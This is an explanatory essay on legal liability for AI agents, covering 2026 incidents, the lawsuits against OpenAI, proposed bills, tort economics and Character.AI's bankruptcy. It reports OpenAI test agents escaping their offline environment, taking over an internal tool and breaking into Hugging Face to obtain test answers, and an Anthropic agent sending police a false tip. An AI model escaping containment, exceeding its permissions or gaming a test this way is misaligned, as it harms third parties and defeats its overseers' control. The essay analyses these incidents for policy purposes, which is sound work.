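### What happened, and when the victims found out

The main victim was Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 about 700 agents running on OpenAI's test models attacked it for roughly two and a half days, according to California's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reached five customer datasets, and the company found no effect on its other datasets, models or hosted applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, which can be true only of OpenAI's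 own customers.

OpenAI had warnings before its agents breached Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a timeline that OpenAI's opponents submitted to a court, drawn largely from OpenAI's own technical report and one by METR. OpenAI meant its test environment to keep the agents offline, but they had reached the internet by 26 May. On 26 June they took control of an internal software tool. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents targeted Hugging Face on 10 July.

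OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR later counted more than 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents carried out the attack.

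An OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

There were many other break-ins. California's list includes RubyGems, a repository of software packages, the German site DseWiki, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

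Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta have also carried out hacks, according to Johnson (2026) in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. The company has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

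The known harm is mostly exposed data and the time victims spent on investigation and repair, which are the losses negligence law is worst at compensating. Ramakrishnan's hypothetical case, in which an agent keeps getting into a stranger's database and the stranger bears the cost of responding, has more or less happened.

### Who has sued, and for what

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim but did not sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Its central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

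LASST relies on California's computer crime statute, which forbids anyone to access a computer, or cause someone else to access it, "knowingly and without permission". Only the computer's owner or lessee can sue directly under that statute, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. A private claimant under that law must have lost money or property, and LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident.

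*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports that argument. The state's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could sue because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. But private claimants cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law. LASST has asked for court orders and lawyers' fees, so a victory would bring Hugging Face and its customers no money.

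The suit also relies on AB 316, which stops a defendant from blaming its AI's autonomy. This gives LASST only limited help, because the computer crime statute still requires a knowing act. LASST has to show that people at OpenAI knew enough to meet that requirement, so it alleges that the company was aware its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

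LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributes Hugging Face's silence to "structural reasons". One possible reason is commercial, since Hugging Face hosts models that OpenAI has released. Its legal options are also limited. American product liability covers products that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was testing an internal research model. The EU's product liability directive has the same limitation, and only people, not companies, can claim under it. The remaining options are negligence, which has a rule against recovering purely financial loss, and the hacking statutes.

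California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the larger case on 16 November, also in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and of creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with rights that a whole community shares). Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

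Bonta is seeking orders to end the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court instead counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading safety promise.

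Nuisance may be the stronger claim. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeal court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for use inside homes knowing it was dangerous. Bonta can cite the weeks of warnings before the attack as evidence of similar knowledge, though the paint makers were selling a product to the public and OpenAI was running a test. The paint makers had to pay to clean up houses, but not to compensate children who had already been poisoned. A court order to contain agents properly would likewise protect future victims without compensating past ones.

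In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm from ChatGPT. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction to block the development of models without independent oversight. Neither San Francisco case had produced a reported ruling by early December.

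### Why the main hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims can also sue under it, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, and have two years to do so.

A CFAA charge is difficult because the statute requires the defendant to have acted "intentionally". Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face, and the company did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face told it. Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute.

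Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the published reports would read like "a criminal indictment" if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". METR found recorded reasoning in which agents described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical". A court can often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but the contents of an agent's logs do not count as the company's knowledge unless someone there read them.

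Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, makes the counter-argument. He told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents could do this. After the second, third or fourth incident, he said, a repeat is at the very least "knowing".

Whether he is right depends on what the company has to know. Suppose a developer runs its agents ten million times a year, and one run in 500,000 ends in a break-in. The developer can expect about 20 break-ins a year and be practically certain of at least one, but it cannot predict which run will go wrong or whose computer the agent will enter. Tort law normally treats this statistical certainty as recklessness or carelessness, not intent. For example, a car maker that knows some of its cars will kill people is not considered to intend those deaths. The American Law Institute's current summary would treat near-certainty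 as intent only when the harm threatens a particular victim or a small group of people in one place.

So repeated incidents are strong evidence of recklessness and stronger evidence of negligence, but fairly weak evidence of intentional access under the CFAA. An incident's own history can be better evidence than the general trend. If LASST's timeline is accurate, OpenAI resumed the tests two days after taking the compromised tool offline, so it knew that these agents had escaped this environment, but it still did not know they would go to Hugging Face.

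Gabriel Weil, a law professor now at the University of Houston who worked on the Rhode Island bill, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

### What the new proposals would require

Three proposals would change what a claimant or prosecutor has to prove.

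| Proposal | Who would be liable | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operator of the agent | It knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |
| The same bill | Developer | It knew or should have known the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan) | Developer | The system caused the harm; reasonable care is no defence |
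| ARCH Act (Future of Life Institute) | Every large developer that contributed to the model | The model caused a catastrophe above a set size |

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced their bill on 1 October, the day after Hawley chaired the hearing at which Ohm spoke. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would amend the CFAA to impose criminal and civil liability, and that the federal and state attorneys general could prosecute.

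The test for developers would fix the main defect in the present law, because "should have known" is close to the ordinary negligence standard and claimants would not have to prove that a developer knew of a particular break-in. But Hawley may not want a test that easy for claimants to meet. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he describes the bill as making firms liable for reckless design. Proving recklessness means showing that a developer noticed a risk and went ahead anyway. Without the company's internal messages, that is much harder than showing that the developer carelessly missed an obvious risk.

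The bill's criminal part will also meet resistance. American criminal law rarely imprisons people for carelessness, but Murphy has said executives could go to jail. Courts might read a stricter mental requirement into the statute, which would recreate the problem the bill is meant to solve.

The bill covers only hacking. It would have given Hugging Face a much better case, but it would not help the two victims of the file deletion, because that agent had permission to use the file store.

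Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on 7 October, goes further. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the proposals, it could help our two victims most, because they would not have to show that anyone in the supply chain was careless. Whether the company could claim its €3 million in lost sales would depend on how the final text defines harm.

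Strict liability would also make OpenAI's state of mind irrelevant to a civil claim by Hugging Face. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended a compromise between the two bills, which would let consumers sue over cyberattacks by agents and impose strict liability for serious injury or death.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written model bills for legislators to adopt. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), is for state legislatures. It would declare the development, training and release of the most powerful AI models an abnormally dangerous activity, which would settle by statute the question that Porcaro and Ramakrishnan dispute under judge-made law.

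A claimant would have to prove that such a model caused one of four things:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

She would not have to prove fault or a defect. Anyone harmed could sue, alone or in a class action, within six years of discovering the injury. Developers would be jointly liable, so she could collect the full damages from one of them. A developer that released its model's weights for download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Businesses that only use or build on someone else's model would be exempt from the act, though not from other laws.

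The act would also void any contract term that makes a customer cover a developer's liability under it, so the loss from a catastrophe would stay with the developers. OpenAI's business terms might include such a requirement.

The ARCH Act is almost the reverse of the Illinois shield that OpenAI supported, because it would make even careful developers pay once 100 people had died. But it has a similar cutoff. If 99 people die, their families must prove negligence or a defect, while one more death would make all 100 claims easier to win. Families may not know for months whether the death toll will reach 100.

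The threshold is easier to reach than it looks, because the bill adds up deaths from all of one developer's models over any 12 months. A hundred unrelated deaths linked to a popular chatbot would count as a catastrophe. The institute may have intended this, but the rule would then target large companies rather than disasters. The bill also defines "frontier AI model" but uses an undefined term, "high-capability AI model", in its exemptions and its rule on released weights.

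None of the 2026 break-ins appears to have come near these thresholds. The one at Hugging Face involved five datasets, which does not amount to a catastrophe, and the act would have changed nothing for the company.

Altman has also floated a liability framework. Hawley, who is suspicious of such offers, complained at the hearing that AI executives say they would love regulation, "except that they want to write all the regulations".

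Several other responses to the break-ins had little to do with compensation. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members unveiled on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A Senate draft in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That could leave victims worse off if the state laws were stronger.

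### The case for relying on existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Former White House chief AI adviser David Sacks also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

There is a serious argument for relying on existing law. Even Ohm, who wants new legislation, praised the common law for being flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. He pointed to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices as possible routes to accountability. California's suit is an example of this flexibility, since Bonta needed no AI statute to bring it. New rules can also slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on, which was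 the main worry of Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, two Republican members of Hawley's subcommittee.

But Bessent assumes that creators are liable, which is in doubt for break-ins. If Weil is right that sometimes nobody would be liable, Bessent's statement is a good argument for Trahan's bill. The administration's December 2025 executive order also discourages states from writing the kind of liability law that would make his assumption true.

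The administration has also put pressure on AI companies. On 29 September, AI executives signed a safety commitment at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. These steps may speed up notification, which would have helped Australia, but they give victims no legal basis to sue.

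### The debate in Europe

When the European Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026, the Commission answered that the Council had been reluctant. That was true in 2024, when governments filed their objections to the AI Liability Directive, but it is a weaker answer now. Czechia had said it could not judge the rules without experience of such cases, and OpenAI's agents have since reached a German website, among other places.

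The break-ins do not answer the other objections. Finland's opposition to disclosure before a lawsuit and France's defence of its own procedure did not depend on whether agents were dangerous. The withdrawn directive would also have been hard to use in these cases, because it took its main duties from the AI Act, which does not apply to testing a model before its release. To use the directive's presumption, Hugging Face would have had to find another duty of care that OpenAI had breached.

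### Which obstacles are left

In Washington, the break-ins ended the argument that harm by autonomous agents was speculative. They also united a Republican and a Democrat behind exposing companies to liability, as concerns about chatbots had done in 2025 with the AI LEAD Act. Almost every earlier proposal had run into disputes over how to divide blame along the supply chain, but that problem did not arise here because a developer that tests its own agent is also its operator.

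Most agents will not be as simple a case, because customers run them with their own instructions and permissions. A rule designed for the Hugging Face case may work badly for the file-deletion case, as Hawley's does.

Developers still hold the evidence. Outsiders know of the 80 incidents because a state attorney general has subpoena powers, and Bonta says OpenAI answered him mostly with public material and redacted documents. A small organisation would get less if an agent copied its employee records.

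The politics have improved only a little for supporters of liability. Democrats won the November 2026 midterms, which should help Trahan because the majority party in a chamber chairs its committees and decides which bills get a hearing. But Trump can veto whatever passes until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Hawley disagrees with much of his own party on liability, so a two-thirds majority looks out of reach unless the administration changes its position or a worse incident occurs.

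Any bill that has not become law lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the AI LEAD Act, the RISE Act and the FRONTIER Act have not become law by then, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and start again from committee. Drafts such as Trahan's would lose less progress because they have not reached committee.

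## What the present rules do to developers' incentives

The lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins concern harm that has already happened, but liability is also meant to prevent harm. Economists have a standard model of how strongly each liability rule encourages precautions.

### The standard model

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, hit a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on whether the burden of a precaution was smaller than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. In the modern form of this test, known as the Hand formula, a company should take a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

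Shavell compared the two main liability rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If courts apply the Hand formula correctly, a company facing negligence claims takes every precaution the formula requires, because it then owes nothing for the accidents that happen anyway. A strictly liable company takes the same precautions because it pays for every accident, so any safeguard that costs less than the damages it prevents saves it money.

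Negligence and strict liability have different effects on how much risky activity a developer undertakes, such as how many models it releases, how many test runs it makes and how many customers it gives access. Suppose a developer has taken every justified precaution, and a release expected to earn it $15 million still carries a 2 per cent chance of a $1 billion accident, an expected harm of $20 million. The developer would release the model under negligence, because strangers would bear the loss, but hold it back under strict liability.

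Holding back the release is the right result if it is worth only $15 million in total. If customers would gain another $10 million on top of what they pay, the release is worth $25 million, and strict liability has stopped something useful. These numbers illustrate Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability.

### When a worthwhile safeguard does not pay

Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5 to 2 per cent. The safeguard prevents $30 million of expected harm, so omitting it would be negligent under the Hand formula. A strictly liable developer that could pay the full $1 billion, and would always lose in court, would also buy the safeguard, because it would save $30 million in expected damages.

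If the developer owns only $300 million, an accident cannot cost it more than that. Cutting the risk by three percentage points is then worth $9 million to the developer, so it skips the safeguard. It would also skip the safeguard if it could pay in full but victims won only 30 per cent of cases, perhaps because they could not get the logs or never learned whose agent did the damage.

The figures are somewhat better under negligence, provided a court would consider it careless to omit the safeguard. A developer that buys it then owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so it avoids liability for the whole 5 per cent risk.

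| Developer's situation | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, always loses | $30 million | $50 million |
| Can pay only $300 million | $9 million | $15 million |
| Can pay in full, victims win 30 per cent of cases | $9 million | $15 million |
| Can pay only $300 million, victims win 30 per cent | $2.7 million | $4.5 million |

The safeguard costs $20 million, so the developer buys it only in the top row. If only its wealth changed, the developer would need about $670 million before the safeguard was worth buying under strict liability, but only $400 million under negligence. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) reached the same general conclusion, that companies stay careful at lower levels of wealth under negligence than under strict liability. In practice, negligence loses some of this advantage because victims have more to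 prove and so win less often.

Under negligence, a developer can also escape liability for omitting a worthwhile safeguard if it would have prevented fewer than half of the accidents. In this example the safeguard would have prevented three accidents out of five, so a victim can show that its absence probably caused her loss. If it had cut the risk only from 5 to 3 per cent, it would have prevented two out of five, and every victim would fail the ordinary causation test. The developer would owe nothing for leaving it out, even though it would have prevented $20 million of expected harm. This could be a common problem in AI because developers usually protect a model with several safeguards that each stop only some failures. Strict liability avoids it because the developer pays whichever safeguard was missing.

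The law also leaves some losses out of the calculation. In the file-deletion case, a court that refuses to compensate lost sales would award at most about 6 per cent of what the two victims lost. Economists partly defend that refusal on the grounds that customers who could not buy from the company probably bought from a competitor, so society lost less than €3 million. EU product liability law also excludes the cost of restoring records, and that defence does not apply to it.

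Indemnity contracts weaken the developer's incentive further, because a software firm that has agreed to indemnify the developer pays in its place. In theory, customers would pay less for a risky agent, and the lower price would pass the cost back to the developer. But customers would have to know which agents are risky, and the makers of widely used agents publish little about safety.

### Character.AI, a company that could not pay

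Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI and was the main defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

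The lawsuits probably hastened Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the business was failing without them. According to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $56.1 million on computing power and $19.7 million on staff from January to August 2026, about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost more than $4 million a month even if nobody had sued it. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also concludes from the filings that legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable anyway.

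The company may also have lost customers because of the lawsuits. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s chat freely with its characters, which presumably reduced revenue, though the published figures don't separate that effect from others.

Victims now have to compete with other creditors. Character Technologies asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would get the app and the models, and people with claims from before the sale could collect only from the proceeds. Some claims can survive such a sale. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that a similar sale by General Motors in 2009 did not bar claims by owners of cars with faulty ignition switches, because nobody had notified them. Users who do not yet know that a chatbot harmed them might make the same argument.

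The company announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash, so the two bids would bring in about $45 million. The court was due to consider them on 7 and 8 December.

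That is already less than the company's debts. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and at that rate it would lose more than $20 million between the filing and the planned closing on 31 December. The company would normally have to cover those losses, pay the bankruptcy lawyers and repay lenders with security over its assets before it paid injured people. Families with pending suits may recover little unless an insurer pays or they can also sue a solvent company, as Garcia did by suing Google.

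In August 2024, two months before Garcia filed the first suit, Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Much of the money went to investors and staff. There is no evidence that the deal was meant to avoid liability, but it shows how little a later judgment against a company can threaten the people who made its early decisions. SB 1047's clause on corporate structure was an attempt to anticipate this problem.

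By 2026 an extra judgment would have cost the company's shareholders nothing, because they had already lost their investment. Other pressures could still affect the company's conduct. Dozens of state attorneys general demanded that any sale include safety and privacy terms, Bot Mutiny reported, and the winning bidder will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

### What the largest developers have to lose

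Anthropic, by contrast, had first-half revenue of about $16.3 billion (linked from EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026), so it could pay a $1 billion judgment. Its incentives are close to those in the top row of the table as long as victims win.

Anthropic's share offering documents list liability among the risks to investors. In an early version, the company said it could face claims over agents that go rogue and called the legal framework uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company also warned that its contracts may not protect it. The public filing of 26 October devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than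 250 in SpaceX's, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

These warnings are weak evidence that liability changes how Anthropic builds models. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. The warnings do show that Anthropic's lawyers consider liability claims possible.

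Anthropic says in its filing that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release when its tests show that more work is needed, and that doing so could damage its competitive position and customer relationships. The losses from delay are immediate and nearly certain, while those from a lawsuit come years later, if at all, and depend on rules that no appeal court has settled. Even a company this size could not pay full damages for the worst accidents, and Anthropic says that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover them.

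In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) concluded that tort law already exposes careless developers to substantial claims. They also concluded that a developer considerably increases its exposure if it falls behind the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and safeguards against misuse. They were much less sure about liability when a third party misuses a model, because courts in different states may treat such cases very differently.

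If they are right, a leading developer's safety practices also put pressure on its competitors, because a claimant suing a competitor can cite those practices in court. That pressure is much weaker if the whole industry is equally lax.

Uncertainty about liability can lead developers to take more care or less. Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that companies tend to take extra care if they are slightly unsure how much a court will require, since each additional precaution lowers the chance of losing. If they are very unsure, precautions protect them little and they may take too few. Developers seem to face this greater uncertainty when a stranger misuses their model. They face less when an agent escapes a test, as OpenAI's did, because they can predict fairly well that a jury will be unsympathetic.

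### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two faults in American law. Claimants have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim to punish the defendant. To change the incentives directly, Weil would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable and make punitive damages much easier to get.

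Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* bases strict liability on the familiar rule for abnormally dangerous activities, comparing developing the most advanced AI to blasting and keeping a pet tiger.

Weil's argument for punitive damages is more original. He writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Strict liability gives even a rich developer no reason to reduce that part of the risk, since no lawsuit would follow a disaster such as human extinction. Weil would add punitive damages to smaller accidents that are a sign of the larger danger, so that developers pay for the risk before a disaster happens.

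Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. At $10 million a life, a little less than American regulators commonly use, the expected harm is $80 billion. If the same weakness in the model is likely to cause 40 lesser accidents, a court could add $2 billion to the damages in each. The developer would then face the full expected cost of the risk even if the catastrophe never happened.

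The amount should depend on how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. An agent mistaking a folder for a duplicate is weak evidence about the chance of disaster, so the software firm in the file-deletion case would owe ordinary damages. An agent breaking out of its test environment and attacking another company is much stronger evidence, so Hugging Face could have claimed a very large sum.

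Weil also wants a duty to insure. By February 2026 his proposal included coverage that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) announcement of one of his talks. Such a duty would stop a judgment-proof start-up from releasing a dangerous model without insurance, at least for the accidents that insurers are willing to cover.

American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to the punitive part of Weil's award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. A victim with a $1 million loss could expect at most about $9 million in punitive damages, not $2 billion. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, which is close to what Weil's award would do.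 Courts review penalties fixed by statute more leniently, so a legislature might get further by imposing a fine, but then the injured person would have no special reason to expose the harm.

### The replies to Weil

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate the most advanced AI. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Liability also makes developers work out which precautions to take, so a regulator doesn't have to know them.

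The four questions in Shavell's 1984 paper on regulation help to show where each side is right. Developers know more about their models than any public authority does, which favours liability. But no developer could pay for the worst accidents, and there might be nobody left to bring a suit, which favours rules that apply before an accident. Weil's own insurance requirement is such a rule. The punitive damages he proposes would work only if smaller accidents happen first, victims notice them, and courts decide before the next model is out. Garcia's lawsuit took about 15 months just to settle.

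In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could give companies strong reasons to eliminate small warning accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He therefore wants courts to give most weight to how much preventing a particular accident would also reduce the larger danger. This is sound in principle, but a jury would have to estimate that reduction from contested expert evidence about events that have never occurred.

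**Developers might hide the evidence.** If every reported near-miss could cost billions, a company would have good reason not to look for them. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic learned only while searching old logs that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the police a false tip. Anthropic told the governments involved months after the events. The agent did very little harm, but under Weil's scheme Anthropic might have preferred never to run the search.

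A known remedy is to charge people who report themselves roughly what they would have expected to pay if they had kept quiet. A developer with a 30 per cent chance of discovery would pay 30 per cent of the full sum if it came forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that the law can reward self-reporting in this way without weakening deterrence. Weil's scheme would need something like this, along with a much higher penalty for concealment.

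**Open-weight developers might withdraw.** A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download earns nothing from most users and cannot recall the copies. Strict liability could leave it with unlimited claims and no income to pay them. Kahn lists the effect on open-source AI among strict liability's main drawbacks. Even an open model that does more good than harm could go unpublished, because its benefits go mostly to people who never pay the developer. Weil could reply that developers should not publish models that do more harm than good, but that would not address the loss of beneficial ones. A foreign developer with no assets within a court's reach might keep publishing anyway.

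Kahn also warns that strict liability could push AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer might earn a few cents when a software firm uses its model to sort a patient's records, yet owe millions if the patient were harmed. It could raise its prices, demand a broader indemnity, or sell its own medical product, where it would control the safeguards and keep the profit. Developers selling their own products wouldn't necessarily hurt safety, because a single company would be responsible for the whole product, but it would hurt competition. A ban on indemnities like the one in the ARCH Act would make this outcome more likely.

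Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that any liability rule is hard to apply when nobody knows whom to sue. California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face hack because the agents belonged to OpenAI, but an agent that copied itself to a rented server and paid its own bills might have no traceable owner. Lopez accepts that nobody has documented such an agent. If investigators could identify the model, the developer that let it escape would still be the natural defendant. For now, the problem is mainly a reason to make agents traceable, as the Linux Foundation's new Agent Name Service tries to do.

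### Evidence from other industries

No study has measured what liability does to AI developers, but economists have studied other defendants for decades, with mixed results.

The most encouraging evidence concerns companies whose customers hurt strangers. Many American states let victims sue a bar that served a drunk driver. The bar is in a similar position to a developer whose model someone else misuses. Rammohan and colleagues (2011) reviewed studies of these laws and found a median of 6.4 per cent fewer alcohol-related road deaths in states that had them. But most of the studies compared states, and a state that passes such a law may also be stricter about drunk driving in other ways.

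Other studies find that liability raises costs without a clear gain in safety. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared American soldiers on active duty, who could not sue over careless treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who could. It also used hospital closures, which moved some soldiers to civilian hospitals where they could sue. Immunity from suits cut spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent, and patients did no worse. Doctors who could be sued seem to have ordered extra tests and treatment mainly to protect themselves. An AI developer might similarly protect itself with a model that refuses harmless medical questions.

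Liability can also make users less careful. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent once an aircraft's manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and retired old planes. This result is a reason not to make developers liable for everything that deployers do. It is less relevant to harm to strangers, who can do almost nothing to protect themselves from an AI agent.

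The best-known study of liability and innovation, by Viscusi and Moore (1993), compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs. Companies with moderate costs spent more on research, about 15 per cent more for the average company in the sample, probably because they redesigned their products to be safer. Companies with very high costs innovated less. These are correlations in data from the early 1980s, and industries with high liability costs differ in many other ways.

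Galasso and Luo (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* A firm called Vitek made jaw implants coated with a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases at great expense and then, like other suppliers, stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents for new implants fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed. In 1998, Congress gave suppliers of materials special protection from liability.

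This is probably the closest precedent for a model that many small firms build on. Claimants turned to the supplier because the smaller firms could not pay damages, and the supplier left the market. Developers are less likely to leave, because models are their main business and implants were a tiny part of DuPont's. The study gives much more support to the worry about free models than to predictions that OpenAI or Google would stop selling theirs.

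Polinsky and Shavell (2010) drew on the wider research to question the value of product liability in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. They argued that reputation and regulation already make companies careful about widely sold products, and that each dollar reaching a victim costs roughly another dollar in legal expenses. Their argument is weakest for harm to third parties, because a customer whose files are lost may switch to another company, but someone who was never a customer can't.

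### What changed after the lawsuits over chatbots

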